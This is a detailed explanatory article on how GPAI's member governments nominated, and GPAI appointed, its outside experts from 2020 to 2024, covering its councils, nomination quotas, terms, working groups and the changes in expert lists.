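# How member governments nominated experts to the Global Partnership on AI, 2020–2024

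## What GPAI was and which bodies dealt with its experts

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was an international initiative through which governments and outside experts worked together on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020, and by late 2022 it had 29 Members. The Members set its direction, and roughly 150 specialists from universities, companies, trade unions, civil society and public bodies wrote its reports. Member governments had nominated most of these specialists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards, housed GPAI's secretariat. GPAI remained a separate entity until 2024, when it combined its work with the OECD's.

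### From a planned panel to 29 Members

The project began on 7 June 2018, when the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted an "International Panel on AI". Science|Business reported that their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that helped establish a consensus on global warming. The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada tied the panel closely to governments by having it produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". The panel would also set up working groups.

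In May 2019 Canada and France published an outline of the organisation. It was to have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups on single topics and a yearly conference of experts, the "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU had by then expressed interest. The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, added that industry, scientists and civil society would sit on the steering committee alongside states. Neither text specified who would choose the experts.

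By September 2019 the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. The United States was the last of the large founders to agree to join. Its officials worried that the group would hamper AI development with rigid standards, and dropped their opposition only in May 2020, partly out of concern about China's influence over the technology. The 15 founders announced the launch on 15 June 2020 in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The statement also set the four themes for the working groups and gave the experts an urgent first task, the use of AI against COVID-19.

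| Date | New Members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Republic of Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | 15 |
| 4 December 2020 | Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Spain | 19 |
| From November 2021 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden | 25 |
| 22 November 2022 | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye | 29 |

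The third step in GPAI's growth is the least certain. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that Israel and four other countries joined at the Paris summit on 11 November 2021, which would bring the total to 24. But the OECD's web page *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, written before the last enlargement, lists 25 Members, six of them new since 2020. Al-Monitor also reported that four applicants were not admitted in Paris, at least for the moment. One admission criterion was the expertise of the AI experts working in the applicant's region, so a country's pool of potential nominees already counted when it applied. The last four Members joined at the Tokyo summit, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Open Forum #29 GPAI* (2022), and the total was still 29 in March 2024.

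### The Council, the Steering Committee and the Secretariat

Final authority lay with the Council, on which every Member had a seat. In 2021 it consisted of ministers or their deputies, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The Council revised the governing rules in Tokyo on 22 November 2022 and split its work between two bodies. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), ministers met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admitted new Members and approved the themes for the experts' work. Officials from all Members met three times a year as the Executive Council, which appointed GPAI Experts and approved the yearly work plan.

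In both formats, Members voted only if at least one of them objected, so an appointment could go through without a vote. If they did vote, a decision needed a two-thirds majority. The Council could also decide in writing, in which case Members normally had two weeks to object.

Three Members shared the chair at any one time: the Lead Chair for the current year, the outgoing chair and the incoming chair. Canada was the first Lead Chair and handed over to France in November 2021. By 2024 India was Lead Chair, with Japan as outgoing chair and Serbia as incoming chair, according to GPAI's *Community* page. The chairs mattered for nominations because all three automatically sat on the Steering Committee.

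The Steering Committee was the only body in which governments and experts made decisions together. It recommended candidates to the Council and assigned appointed experts to working groups. In 2021 it had five government and six non-government seats. ActuIA, a French trade publication, listed the first holders after the Montréal summit of December 2020. Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States held the government seats. The non-government seats were held by Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts' plenary; Ashley Llorens for science; Francesca Rossi for industry; Carly Kind for civil society; Christina Colclough for labour; and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for international organisations.

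The 2022 rules added a sixth government seat, which made the two sides equal. Three of the six seats went to the Council chairs. The Executive Council filled the other three and had to reserve one for an emerging or developing country. The expert side still consisted of the elected chair of all the experts and one representative each for science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. The Chair of the Council and the chair of the experts presided jointly.

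Contested decisions in the committee also needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes when all twelve seats were filled. Neither the governments nor the experts could therefore pass a disputed recommendation alone, but either side could block one if its members voted together. Empty seats could upset this balance, since a seat stayed vacant if too few people stood for it. The committee only recommended appointments, and the Executive Council, which consisted entirely of governments, made them.

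The Secretariat at the OECD served these two bodies. It prepared their meetings and papers, organised the election of the three government members who were not Council chairs, and handled official correspondence. Members were expected to fund the Secretariat in equal shares through voluntary contributions. Its staff took no part in the technical side of the experts' work. The OECD itself was closer to that work, since it was a permanent observer, sent its own specialists to the working groups and ran a separate network of AI experts, ONE AI. GPAI acknowledged on its website that some people belonged to both networks.

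### The expert group, its four working groups and the centres

Everyone the Council appointed joined the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), which early documents call the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary. In late 2021 GPAI put the MEG's size at 100 to 150 people. The MEG met at least once a year, at the GPAI summit, and elected its chair for a year at a time. It proposed themes for the following year, wrote an annual report, and reviewed the working groups' results before they went to the Council.

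Most of the labour took place in the four working groups:

- Responsible AI, which at first had a subgroup on the response to the pandemic. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who founded the Mila institute in Québec, was among its first co-chairs.
- Data Governance.
- Future of Work, under Yuko Harayama of the Japanese research institute RIKEN and Wilhelm Bauer of Fraunhofer IAO, a German institute for industrial engineering.
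- Innovation and Commercialization, which paid special attention to small and medium-sized firms.

Under the 2022 rules, an expert who wanted to join a group had to tell the Steering Committee. Each group then chose its own co-chairs and proposed projects, which went through the Steering Committee to the Executive Council for approval. At least three experts led each project. A group could also bring in "external experts" to fill a gap in its knowledge, and they did not need to be appointed as GPAI Experts. GPAI (2023) counted 13 external experts alongside the 33 GPAI Experts in the Innovation and Commercialization group.

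Two nationally funded centres served the experts as the Secretariat served the governments. They organised meetings, supported projects, and ran the elections for the MEG chair and the non-government seats on the Steering Committee. GPAI called them Centres of Expertise at first, and Expert Support Centres from 2022. The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) covered Responsible AI and Data Governance. The Paris centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, covered Future of Work and Innovation and Commercialization.

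Canada's federal government promised up to C$10 million over five years for CEIMIA and GPAI, and Québec had already set aside C$5 million, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020). An agreement between the two governments also allowed Québec to recommend experts for the working groups as part of the Canadian delegation. The Paris centre also had national funding; the OECD's page on the *Inria Centre of the GPAI Expert Community* mentions "national funding and support" for all the centres. Under the 2022 rules, none of the centres could draw on the Secretariat's budget. The host countries therefore largely paid for the administrative support given to other Members' experts.

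Japan proposed a third centre at the ministerial meeting in India in December 2023, partly to support projects on generative AI, and the Members agreed. It opened on 1 July 2024 inside Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). The centre's secretary-general was Harayama, the former co-chair of the Future of Work group.

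### What an expert took on

An appointment lasted three years and could be renewed. In 2021 GPAI expected experts to give about six to eight hours a month to working group meetings. Experts received no fee and paid for their own travel and accommodation, though they could ask their country or employer to cover these costs. Member governments, by contrast, paid for the officials they sent.

Experts served as individuals and represented neither a country nor an organisation. They did not need to be nationals of a Member. Before starting, they had to declare that they had no conflict of interest and commit to the OECD's principles on AI, which were adopted in 2019 and cover matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability. If a conflict arose later, they had to withdraw from the decision concerned. The Executive Council could end the participation of anyone it judged to have such a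 conflict or to have acted against those principles.

Governments did not always describe their nominees in these terms. When Poland joined in December 2020, the Polish government's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* introduced two "experts representing Poland". They were Bogumił Kamiński, a professor at the Warsaw School of Economics, and Robert Kroplewski, a lawyer who was also the digital affairs minister's plenipotentiary for the information society. The phrase may just be a press officer's shorthand, and GPAI openly drew experts from the public sector, among other fields. Still, it is hard to see how someone with a minister's mandate could set it aside when serving as an expert. The travel rule also tied experts to their governments, though more weakly, since an expert whose employer would not pay the fare might have to ask the nominating government for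 it.

### What the experts produced

The working groups wrote reports, built tools and datasets, and could make practical recommendations. GPAI left high-level AI norms and policy to others and stayed out of national defence. Its projects were meant to help Members apply existing principles. The Future of Work group, for example, started by collecting real cases of AI use inside companies, as Harayama and Bauer explained in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*. A later project, described in CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective* (2023), developed a roadmap for using AI in climate action and to protect biodiversity.

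The Responsible AI group's draft roadmap on AI and climate change was on the programme at COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). At the Paris summit, the Canadian minister urged the other Members to use the experts' recommendations. The MEG's 2022 annual report addressed a set of these recommendations directly to Member governments, with a GPAI disclaimer attributing the contents to the experts' personal opinions.

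Governments had a good deal of control over this work before it began, but much less over the finished text. They approved the themes and projects, and a single Member could stop a planned collaboration that involved significant outside money or support by objecting to it. Members could comment on drafts, but under the 2022 rules the project leads had to approve each working group output, and the group's GPAI Experts were solely responsible for it. A government that wanted a certain kind of knowledge or outlook in a report therefore had its best chance when it decided whom to nominate.

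The Future of Work group dealt with the effect of AI on workers, but only one of its 34 experts in 2021 came from a trade union. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report November 2021* (2021) lists 25 of the others under science, seven under industry and one under government.

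## How experts were nominated, appointed and assigned to working groups

In 2020, GPAI's founding governments named experts directly to the working groups. From 2021, specialists could also apply on their own behalf, and new experts joined the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG) before being assigned to a working group. The November 2022 terms of reference kept both routes, limited each Member to three nominees and capped the total number of experts.

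| | 2020 | 2021 | From 22 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who put experts forward | Founding Members; UNESCO for some | Members, or the experts themselves | Members, or the experts themselves |
| Limit on numbers | None known | 15 places for self-nominated experts | Three nominees per Member; in total, six times the number of Members |
| Final decision | Unclear | Council, for self-nominated experts | Executive Council |
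| Length of term | One to two years, renewable | Three years | Three years, renewable |
| Way into a working group | Direct nomination | Assignment at the start of each year | Assignment by the Steering Committee |

### 2020: direct nomination to a working group

Governments assembled the first working groups with some help from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2025) describes the Responsible AI group as of 30 November 2020. The 15 founders had designated all 30 members except those UNESCO had recommended, and all 30 acted "with full independence" once in the group. Three were based in countries that had not yet joined GPAI (Argentina, the Netherlands and Sweden), so even at the start experts did not have to come from member countries. Academics made up 63% of the group. The group wanted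 a better balance and more people from the Global South, but without open applications this depended on whom governments and international bodies named next.

New Members used the same method. Spain, which joined in December 2020, nominated a Berlin-based researcher directly to the Future of Work group, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Manuel Cebrian appointed to "Future of Work" working group*. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2025) explains that the Data Governance group, which had 25 experts and two observers, also expected the 2021 enlargement to bring in more people.

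UNESCO's recommendations gave people from non-member countries a way to join GPAI's working groups. Alison Gillwald headed Research ICT Africa, a think tank in South Africa, a country that never joined GPAI. She received an invitation to the Data Governance group in early 2021 and was co-chairing its work on data justice by May, according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA joins the global partnership on artificial intelligence* (2021). It is not clear who sent the invitation, but GPAI's November 2022 list of experts has "South Africa / UNESCO" next to her name.

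It is also unclear whether governments faced a limit on how many experts they could nominate in 2020. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) quotes the criteria for admitting countries from the terms of reference that preceded the 2022 revision, but no quota for experts from that period has come to light. The later limit of three per Member does not seem to have applied, since the consultancy PwC counted 14 experts from Japan taking part in GPAI in the fiscal year 2020. However, PwC does not break down the count by nominator, so the Japanese government may not have nominated all 14.

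Specialists without a government's backing had no formal way to apply. On an early web page about expert participation, GPAI invited them to contact the centre that dealt with their subject. They could still attend some events. About 200 experts, including some from outside the working groups, came to the first plenary in December 2020.

### 2021: fifteen places for self-nominated experts

GPAI opened a second route in 2021 and admitted 15 self-nominated experts. According to GPAI's FAQ of November 2021, the two centres ran a competition, the Steering Committee selected the candidates, and the Council approved them. The experts' side held six of the committee's eleven seats at the time, which gave it a strong influence on the selection, but governments made the final decision in the Council.

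The FAQ describes no competition for Members' nominees, so a government could offer a place to someone it knew. Applicants without a government sponsor had to compete for 15 places, or 10% to 15% of the MEG, which had 100 to 150 experts in all.

Applicants submitted their documents through an online form hosted on JotForm, a commercial form service. The FAQ and CEIMIA's *Guide to fill this application form*, which is undated, list nearly the same items:

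- a curriculum vitae;
- a statement of interest of no more than 500 words;
- personal information and details of the candidate's background;
- one reference letter, which was optional.

In the 500-word statement, candidates had to explain why they wanted to join and what they hoped to contribute, and give evidence of their impact so far. They also had to describe activities that showed they shared GPAI's values, as set out in the OECD's recommendation on AI. The FAQ says candidates should demonstrate "a track-record of excellence" but gives no scoring system. Because the reference letter was optional, the choice must have rested mainly on the CV and the statement.

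GPAI planned another call for May 2022, open for 45 days. It is unclear how many people applied in either year, or how many experts the 2022 call produced. The lists of experts generally give a person's employer and country but not how the person joined. The call's success rate, which would show how open this route was in practice, is therefore unknown.

### The limits of November 2022

Under the revised terms of reference, each Member could nominate up to three GPAI Experts. The total number of experts serving at one time could not exceed six times the number of Members, but this overall cap did not entitle each Member to six experts.

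With 29 Members, the largest possible numbers were:

- 29 × 6 = 174 experts in total;
- 29 × 3 = 87 experts nominated by Members, if the limit of three applied to those serving at one time.

On this reading, governments could fill exactly half of the places, which would fit another new rule requiring a balance between member-nominated and self-nominated experts. But the wording does not settle this, because "at one time" applies to the total cap and no period is given for the limit of three.

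If each Member could nominate three people every year, then with three-year terms it could have nine nominees in office, and 29 Members could have 261. Only the total cap would have limited them, and governments could have filled all 174 places themselves. The rules also did not specify whether a renewed appointment counted as one of the three nominations, or whether the limit covered experts a government had nominated before 2022.

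GPAI probably already had more experts than the cap allowed when the Council adopted it. The membership list from November 2022 names about 180 people, and the terms of reference did not provide for reducing a group that was too large. A year later the number was well below the limit. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) gives the group's size as 150, though the report's annex names only about 125 people.

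The four countries that joined in November 2022 are the best test of the limit of three nominees, since they had no earlier ones. A year later the annex listed two experts for Argentina, three each for Senegal and Serbia, and four for Türkiye. These numbers roughly fit a limit of three nominees in office per Member, if one of the Turkish experts had applied independently. The limit is harder to check for older Members. METI, Japan's economy ministry, reported 14 participating experts from Japan for fiscal year 2022, but some may have been self-nominated, and others may have been serving terms that began before the limit existed.

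The new rules reserved no places for self-nominated experts, who had a fixed 15 places in 2021. If Members used no more than 87 places, at least 87 remained for other applicants, nearly six times the 2021 number. However, GPAI did not set a number for the required "balance".

The 2022 rules ended UNESCO's special position, at least on paper, by recognising nominations only from Members and from the experts themselves. A candidate whom UNESCO favoured therefore needed a Member's nomination or had to apply directly. The November 2022 list showed UNESCO's name beside three experts: Gillwald, Julie Owono of Internet Sans Frontières and Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights Hub. Only Falconer was still on the list a year later, by then with just Ghana's name beside hers.

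### Recommendation and appointment

Under the 2022 rules, self-nominated candidates sent the Secretariat a CV and a letter explaining why they wanted to take part and confirming that they supported the values in the OECD's recommendation. GPAI could ask them for more information. The terms of reference did not require these documents for a Member's nominee or require the Member to explain its choice.

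GPAI gave conflicting directions about where to apply. An FAQ on the Indian government's AI portal, GPAI's most direct guidance for the period when India was preparing to take the chair, repeated the rule that applications went to the Secretariat. The experts' annual report of November 2023 invited people to apply "directly" to the MEG and gave the email addresses of the Montréal and Paris centres. The centres had run the 2021 competition, so perhaps they forwarded applications. The report confirms that people could still nominate themselves at the end of 2023, and it mentions no deadline.

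In recommending and appointing experts, the Steering Committee and the Executive Council both had to work towards several kinds of balance:

- between science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations;
- between member-nominated and self-nominated experts;
- across nationalities, genders and other forms of diversity.

GPAI set no targets for any of these and did not rank them. The rule did not include the public sector among the groups to be balanced, so it gave no clear basis for limiting the number of civil servants. The two bodies could also choose only from people who had been nominated or had applied. If most governments nominated professors and few trade unionists applied, the Steering Committee could leave some professors out, but it could not nominate a trade unionist itself. In November 2023, trade union representatives made up 2% of the MEG.

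Both bodies voted on a candidate only if someone objected. Under the two-thirds rule, a contested appointment needed 20 votes in the Executive Council if all 29 Members took part, so ten Members could block it. One Member could force a vote but not veto a candidate. In the Steering Committee, with all twelve seats filled, five opponents could block a recommendation.

This procedure probably favoured governments' nominees, because a Member that opposed one had to object to another government's choice and trigger a formal vote. Opposing a self-nominated candidate did not risk offending a government. However, the Executive Council appointed people "on the basis of" the committee's recommendation, and the rules described no way for it to appoint anyone the committee had not recommended. The six expert representatives could therefore have blocked a government's nominee by acting together, but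 it is unclear whether they ever did. The terms of reference did not provide for an appeal or require either body to give reasons for rejecting a candidate.

### Conflicts of interest

The Secretariat and the centres were responsible for making sure that all experts, however they had joined, met the conflict-of-interest rules. The Executive Council could set up a committee to deal with complaints, and in urgent cases it could review them itself with the Steering Committee.

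The terms of reference included a duty to withdraw from a decision "where self-interest is involved", but did not define self-interest or give examples. The duty would clearly have covered someone who stood to profit from a project. It is less certain whether it covered an official working on a report about their own ministry's policy. GPAI expressly welcomed experts from the public sector, so government employment alone can hardly have counted as a conflict of interest. The Executive Council had the power to issue further guidance on handling such cases.

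### Length of term and renewal

Official pages differ on how long experts served. The early page on expert participation gives a renewable term of one to two years, while the FAQ of November 2021, GPAI's "About" page and the 2022 rules all give three years. GPAI most likely lengthened the term during 2021 and left the older page online. It is uncertain how this affected the first experts, who had joined in 2020 for a shorter term. The list of experts fell from about 180 people in November 2022 to about 125 a year later. Many three-year terms ending in 2023 could explain the drop, but people may also have resigned or left for other reasons.

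The Executive Council could reappoint an expert any number of times, whereas the chair of the MEG could be re-elected only twice. If the Council did not reappoint an expert who was in the middle of a project, the Steering Committee could extend the expert's term until the project ended, so that the project did not lose one of its leaders. The committee could not otherwise keep an expert in office without the Council's approval.

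People spoke loosely about these terms. For example, Inma Martínez, the chair of the MEG, accepted her appointment as an expert in 2021, and wrote in the annual report of November 2023 that she was "confirmed one more year" as a member-nominated expert and as chair. The chair's post did run for a year at a time, but her term as an expert should have lasted until 2024 anyway, so the extra year may have been the last of her original three.

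Experts no longer had fixed terms once GPAI joined its work with the OECD's. The concept note GPAI approved for the integrated partnership provided for rolling nominations and set no limit on how long experts could serve (GPAI, 2024).

### Assignment to a working group

GPAI appointed experts to the MEG and assigned them to working groups in separate decisions. As of 2021, it made the assignments at the beginning of each calendar year. Under the 2022 rules, the Steering Committee decided the assignments. It had to consider the experts' stated wishes and the importance of "diversity and inclusion" across the groups, but neither was binding.

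This took a formal power away from individual governments. In 2020 a government could choose both the person and the subject, as Spain did with its nominee for the Future of Work group. After 2022 a government that wanted a labour economist in that group could nominate one, but relied on the economist to request that group. A committee then decided the final placement. Most Members had no seat on it, although its government members were supposed to represent the views of all Members.

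The rules set no minimum or maximum group size. In November 2022 the lists named 64 experts in Responsible AI, 43 in Data Governance, 42 in Innovation and Commercialization and 36 in Future of Work. Experts could belong to more than one group, and five people were in two. These five included both experts Poland had introduced in 2020. Kamiński sat in Responsible AI and Future of Work, and Kroplewski sat in Data Governance and Innovation and Commercialization. A government with few nominees could therefore have experts in several groups.

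The groups also sought project advisers who, like external experts, needed no appointment. In 2021 the Data Governance group planned to recruit advisers with experience in the Global South and in marginalised communities, according to Research ICT Africa. By 2023 the MEG was inviting interested specialists to join its Project Advisory Groups, where they could comment on a project's direction and review its research.

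## Whom governments nominated, and how they chose

Member governments could find their nominees however they liked. The governments of Germany, India, Ireland and New Zealand are not known to have held open calls for their own nominees. The best evidence of how governments chose comes from a few announcements and GPAI's lists of experts.

### Selection inside governments

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, announced on the day GPAI started that it had a place in the Responsible AI group as "one of the very few civil society organizations". It did not mention an application or say who had nominated it. The expert list annexed to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* of November 2022 places AlgorithmWatch's executive director, Matthias Spielkamp, under Germany, so the German government probably nominated him. If so, it chose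 him before GPAI formally existed.

IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, described GPAI's nomination rules in some detail but did not explain how India picked its own candidates. India seems to have looked mainly within public science, since nine of the 13 people listed under India in 2022 worked at technical institutes or public research bodies, such as the Indian Institute of Science and the state computing centre C-DAC.

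Ireland's government is one of the few to have confirmed that it nominated an expert. Its Department of Enterprise calls Susan Leavy, an AI ethics researcher at University College Dublin, "one of Ireland's nominees", but does not explain how she was chosen. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, reported that Edward McDonnell, the director of Ireland's Centre for Applied AI (CeADAR), was the first Irish person to join GPAI, but did not explain how he was selected either. It also wrote that Ireland belonged to GPAI through the EU, whereas GPAI counted Ireland as a Member in its own right. Barry O'Sullivan, a professor in Cork, was probably nominated by the EU rather than Ireland, since the Irish government's profile of him lists him as representing the EU at GPAI.

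Several governments seem to have turned to people who had already advised them. The OECD's participant list for its earlier expert group on AI includes Olivia Erdelyi under New Zealand, Robert Kroplewski under Poland and Marko Grobelnik under Slovenia. All three later appeared in GPAI under the same countries. The EU similarly turned to members of the expert group that had drafted its approach to AI ethics. O'Sullivan had been that group's vice-chair, and its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was on GPAI's 2022 list under the EU. The Polish government described Poland's admission to GPAI as a result of more than two years' work in these two groups.

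The timetable in 2020 may have encouraged this. The Responsible AI group first met on 31 July, about six weeks after the launch, which left little time for a competition.

### The first Responsible AI group

The group's 30 members in November 2020 were based in 17 countries. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had three each. Canada, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Slovenia had two each, and seven other countries had one each. According to GPAI, 14 members had a technical background and 16 came from the social sciences, humanities and related fields. Its percentages work out to 19 academics, five people from companies, four from non-profits and two from the public sector. Twelve members were women.

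These figures show where people worked, which was not always the country that nominated them. Marta Kwiatkowska was at Oxford and Vincent Müller at Eindhoven, but GPAI listed both under "EU" in 2022. Virginia Dignum's employer, Umeå University in Sweden, announced her appointment in *Virginia Dignum joins the Global Partnership on AI*, although Sweden was not a founding Member. GPAI listed her under "Sweden / France" in 2022, so France may have nominated her.

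If the 2022 labels indicate who nominated whom, the group looks much more evenly spread across the founders. Nine of the 15 founders had two experts, four had one, and France and the United States had three each. The other two experts were Julie Owono, whom GPAI listed under UNESCO, and Carolina Aguerre in Argentina.

The Future of Work group had a similar pattern in November 2022. Eleven Members had exactly two experts in it, and only France had more. This looks like an informal allotment of about two experts per Member in each working group, although no written rule has been found. With four groups, each Member would have about eight experts.

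GPAI (2020) reported that all 15 founders and the OECD had also designated members to the pandemic subgroup. GPAI merged the subgroup into the Responsible AI group in February 2022, which helps explain why that group was so large by the end of that year.

### From 180 experts to 125

The table counts each person on the 2022 and 2023 lists once, even if they sat in two working groups. It counts people with a double label that includes the EU under the EU, and Dignum under Sweden. The last column shows how many people on the 2022 list were still listed in 2023.

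| Member | November 2022 | November 2023 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders, June 2020** | **129** | **62** | **47** |
| India | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| United States | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| France | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Japan | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Canada | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Germany | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Slovenia | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Mexico | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| European Union | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 7 | 2 | 2 |
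| New Zealand | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Republic of Korea | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Australia | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Joined December 2020** | **26** | **23** | **22** |
| Spain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Brazil | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Poland | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Joined from November 2021** | **15** | **17** | **14** |
| Denmark | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Belgium | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Czech Republic | 2 | 3 | 2 |
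| Ireland | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Israel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Joined November 2022** | **1** | **12** | **0** |
| Argentina | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Senegal | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Serbia | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Other or no country** | **9** | **11** | **5** |
| **Total** | **180** | **125** | **88** |

In one year, 92 people left the list and 37 joined. Almost all of those who left were founding members' experts. The founders kept 36% of their experts on the list, compared with 85% for the countries that joined in December 2020 and 93% for those that joined a year later.

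Three-year terms that began in mid-2020 would explain this pattern well. Of the 30 members of the first Responsible AI group, 29 were still GPAI Experts in November 2022, but only nine were a year later.

The new limit of three nominees per Member probably affected how many of these places governments filled again. In November 2022 only Sweden had exactly three experts. A year later twelve Members did, including Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, which had started with between seven and nine. But Australia, Italy and Mexico fell to two, so the limit was not the only cause. Perhaps some experts did not want another term, or governments had lost interest. Some Members with three experts could also have had two nominees and one person who had applied independently.

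Spain and Poland kept nine and six experts, well above the limit. There are three possible explanations:

- **The labels show residence.** This does not work for Spain. Its nominee Manuel Cebrián worked in Berlin, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and Lucía Velasco was at the European University Institute in Italy. A list by residence would give Spain fewer experts.
- **Some had nominated themselves.** This may be true of a few, but the 2021 competition had only 15 places, and Cebrián, Inma Martínez and Poland's first two experts were government nominees.
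- **Earlier terms were still running.** Both countries joined in December 2020, so three-year terms that began in early 2021 would have lasted until early 2024. All 15 of their experts were on both lists.

A later list supports the third explanation. GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists the group's participants as of some point after December 2023. By then, five of the eight experts from countries that had joined in December 2020 had left, including two of the three Spaniards and one of the two Poles. Only two of the group's other 36 experts had left.

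Unexpired terms are a weaker explanation for founders that stayed above the limit, such as Japan with eight experts and France, India and the United States with seven each. Some of these experts probably nominated themselves. For example, Amir Banifatemi, Vilas Dhar and Stuart Russell were observers of the Responsible AI group in 2020 and appeared as experts under the United States in 2023, so they may have applied on their own. Other experts may have had their terms extended to finish projects.

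### What the lists cannot show

The lists omit how experts joined, and their country labels sometimes show the country that nominated an expert and sometimes the country where the expert worked. A few labels also seem to be wrong. In 2022 Peter-Paul Verbeek appeared under Denmark, although his employer, the University of Twente, is in the Netherlands. The same list gave Kroplewski's affiliation as "Minister for Digitalisation of the Information Society", but he was the minister's plenipotentiary.

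The 2023 list is messier. It names Matthias Peissner twice, splits Kyoko Yoshinaga's affiliation between two places, and merges Grobelnik's entry with that of Mausam, a professor in Delhi. The table counts Nicolas Miailhe under France in 2022, but the 2023 list gives no country for him.

The bigger problem is that GPAI counted 25 more experts in 2023 than it named, so some apparent departures may be omissions. Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Japan and Anurag Agrawal of India are on the 2022 list and the later one, but not the 2023 list. But even if all 25 missing people were experts whom founders had nominated before 2022, the founders would have kept only 72 of their 129, or 56%, still a smaller share than later Members kept.

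### How balanced the experts were

In 2023 GPAI gave the following breakdown of its 150 experts by sector:

| Sector | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% | 84 |
| Industry | 21% | 32 |
| Civil society | 8% | 12 |
| International organisations | 7% | 10 |
| Government | 6% | 9 |
| Trade unions | 2% | 3 |

Women made up 33%, or about 50 people, compared with 40% of the first Responsible AI group. GPAI again said it wanted more women and more experts from poorer countries.

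No government had to balance its nominees across sectors, though Germany seems to have tried. Its nine experts in 2022 included four researchers and people from the trade union confederation, the Federation of German Industries and AlgorithmWatch. A year later those three organisations were no longer on the list, and the four remaining Germans were two researchers and the heads of two bodies that promote AI in business. With fewer places, a government could hardly cover every sector or subject. New Zealand's three remaining experts all sat in Responsible AI, and Canada no longer had anyone in Innovation and Commercialization.

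The regional balance changed less than one might expect from the turnover. Experts under European labels, not counting Türkiye, made up about half of each list. The number listed under African countries rose from three to six, mainly because Senegal joined. The number under Latin American and Caribbean countries fell from 16 to 11, largely because Mexico lost six. GPAI's enlargement therefore brought in some of the people it had said it lacked, but losses among founding Members removed others.

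### Officials, company staff and experts from outside GPAI

About nine people on the 2023 list worked for a ministry, a prime minister's office or a public agency, or advised a minister. This is consistent with GPAI's figure of 6%. They included Stefan Badža from the Serbian prime minister's office, Massamba Badiane from Senegal's digital ministry and Yeong Zee Kin from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Both of Israel's experts were government officials in 2022 and in 2023.

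One of them, Yuval Roitman, worked at the Israeli Ministry of Justice and sat in the Responsible AI group. He is missing from the later list, which includes Sarith Felber with the affiliation "Ministry of Justice", presumably the same one. If the ministry simply gave his place to a colleague, it treated the place as a seat in a national delegation, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that experts served as individuals.

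Officials could be experts, but the GPAI rules reserved the chair of the Multistakeholder Expert Group and the other expert seats on the Steering Committee for people from the five non-government sectors. An official could still lead a project and approve its report, although each report had to name the experts who had approved it.

Employers outside government also treated these places partly as their own. AlgorithmWatch called itself a member of the working group and said it would use its membership to press for its aims, including possible bans on some uses of AI. McDonnell told Silicon Republic that his appointment gave CeADAR "a great opportunity to influence the work of the committee". Jack Clark, who worked for the AI company OpenAI in 2020 and for its rival Anthropic in 2022, kept his place in the group when he moved, which is closer to what the rules intended. By 2023 OpenAI had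 another employee, Sarah Shoker, among the Data Governance experts.

Some company experts worked on subjects related to their employers' business. Joaquín Quiñonero of LinkedIn was in the Responsible AI group, which planned a study with a social media company on changing its recommendation algorithms, though it is unclear whether he took part. All experts had to make conflict-of-interest declarations, but GPAI's lists do not include them. The rule against work on national defence did not exclude people from defence companies. Palmer Luckey of the American arms maker Anduril was in the Future of Work group in 2022, and Franco Alcaraz of the security and defence arm of INVAP, an Argentine state company, joined Innovation and Commercialization in 2023.

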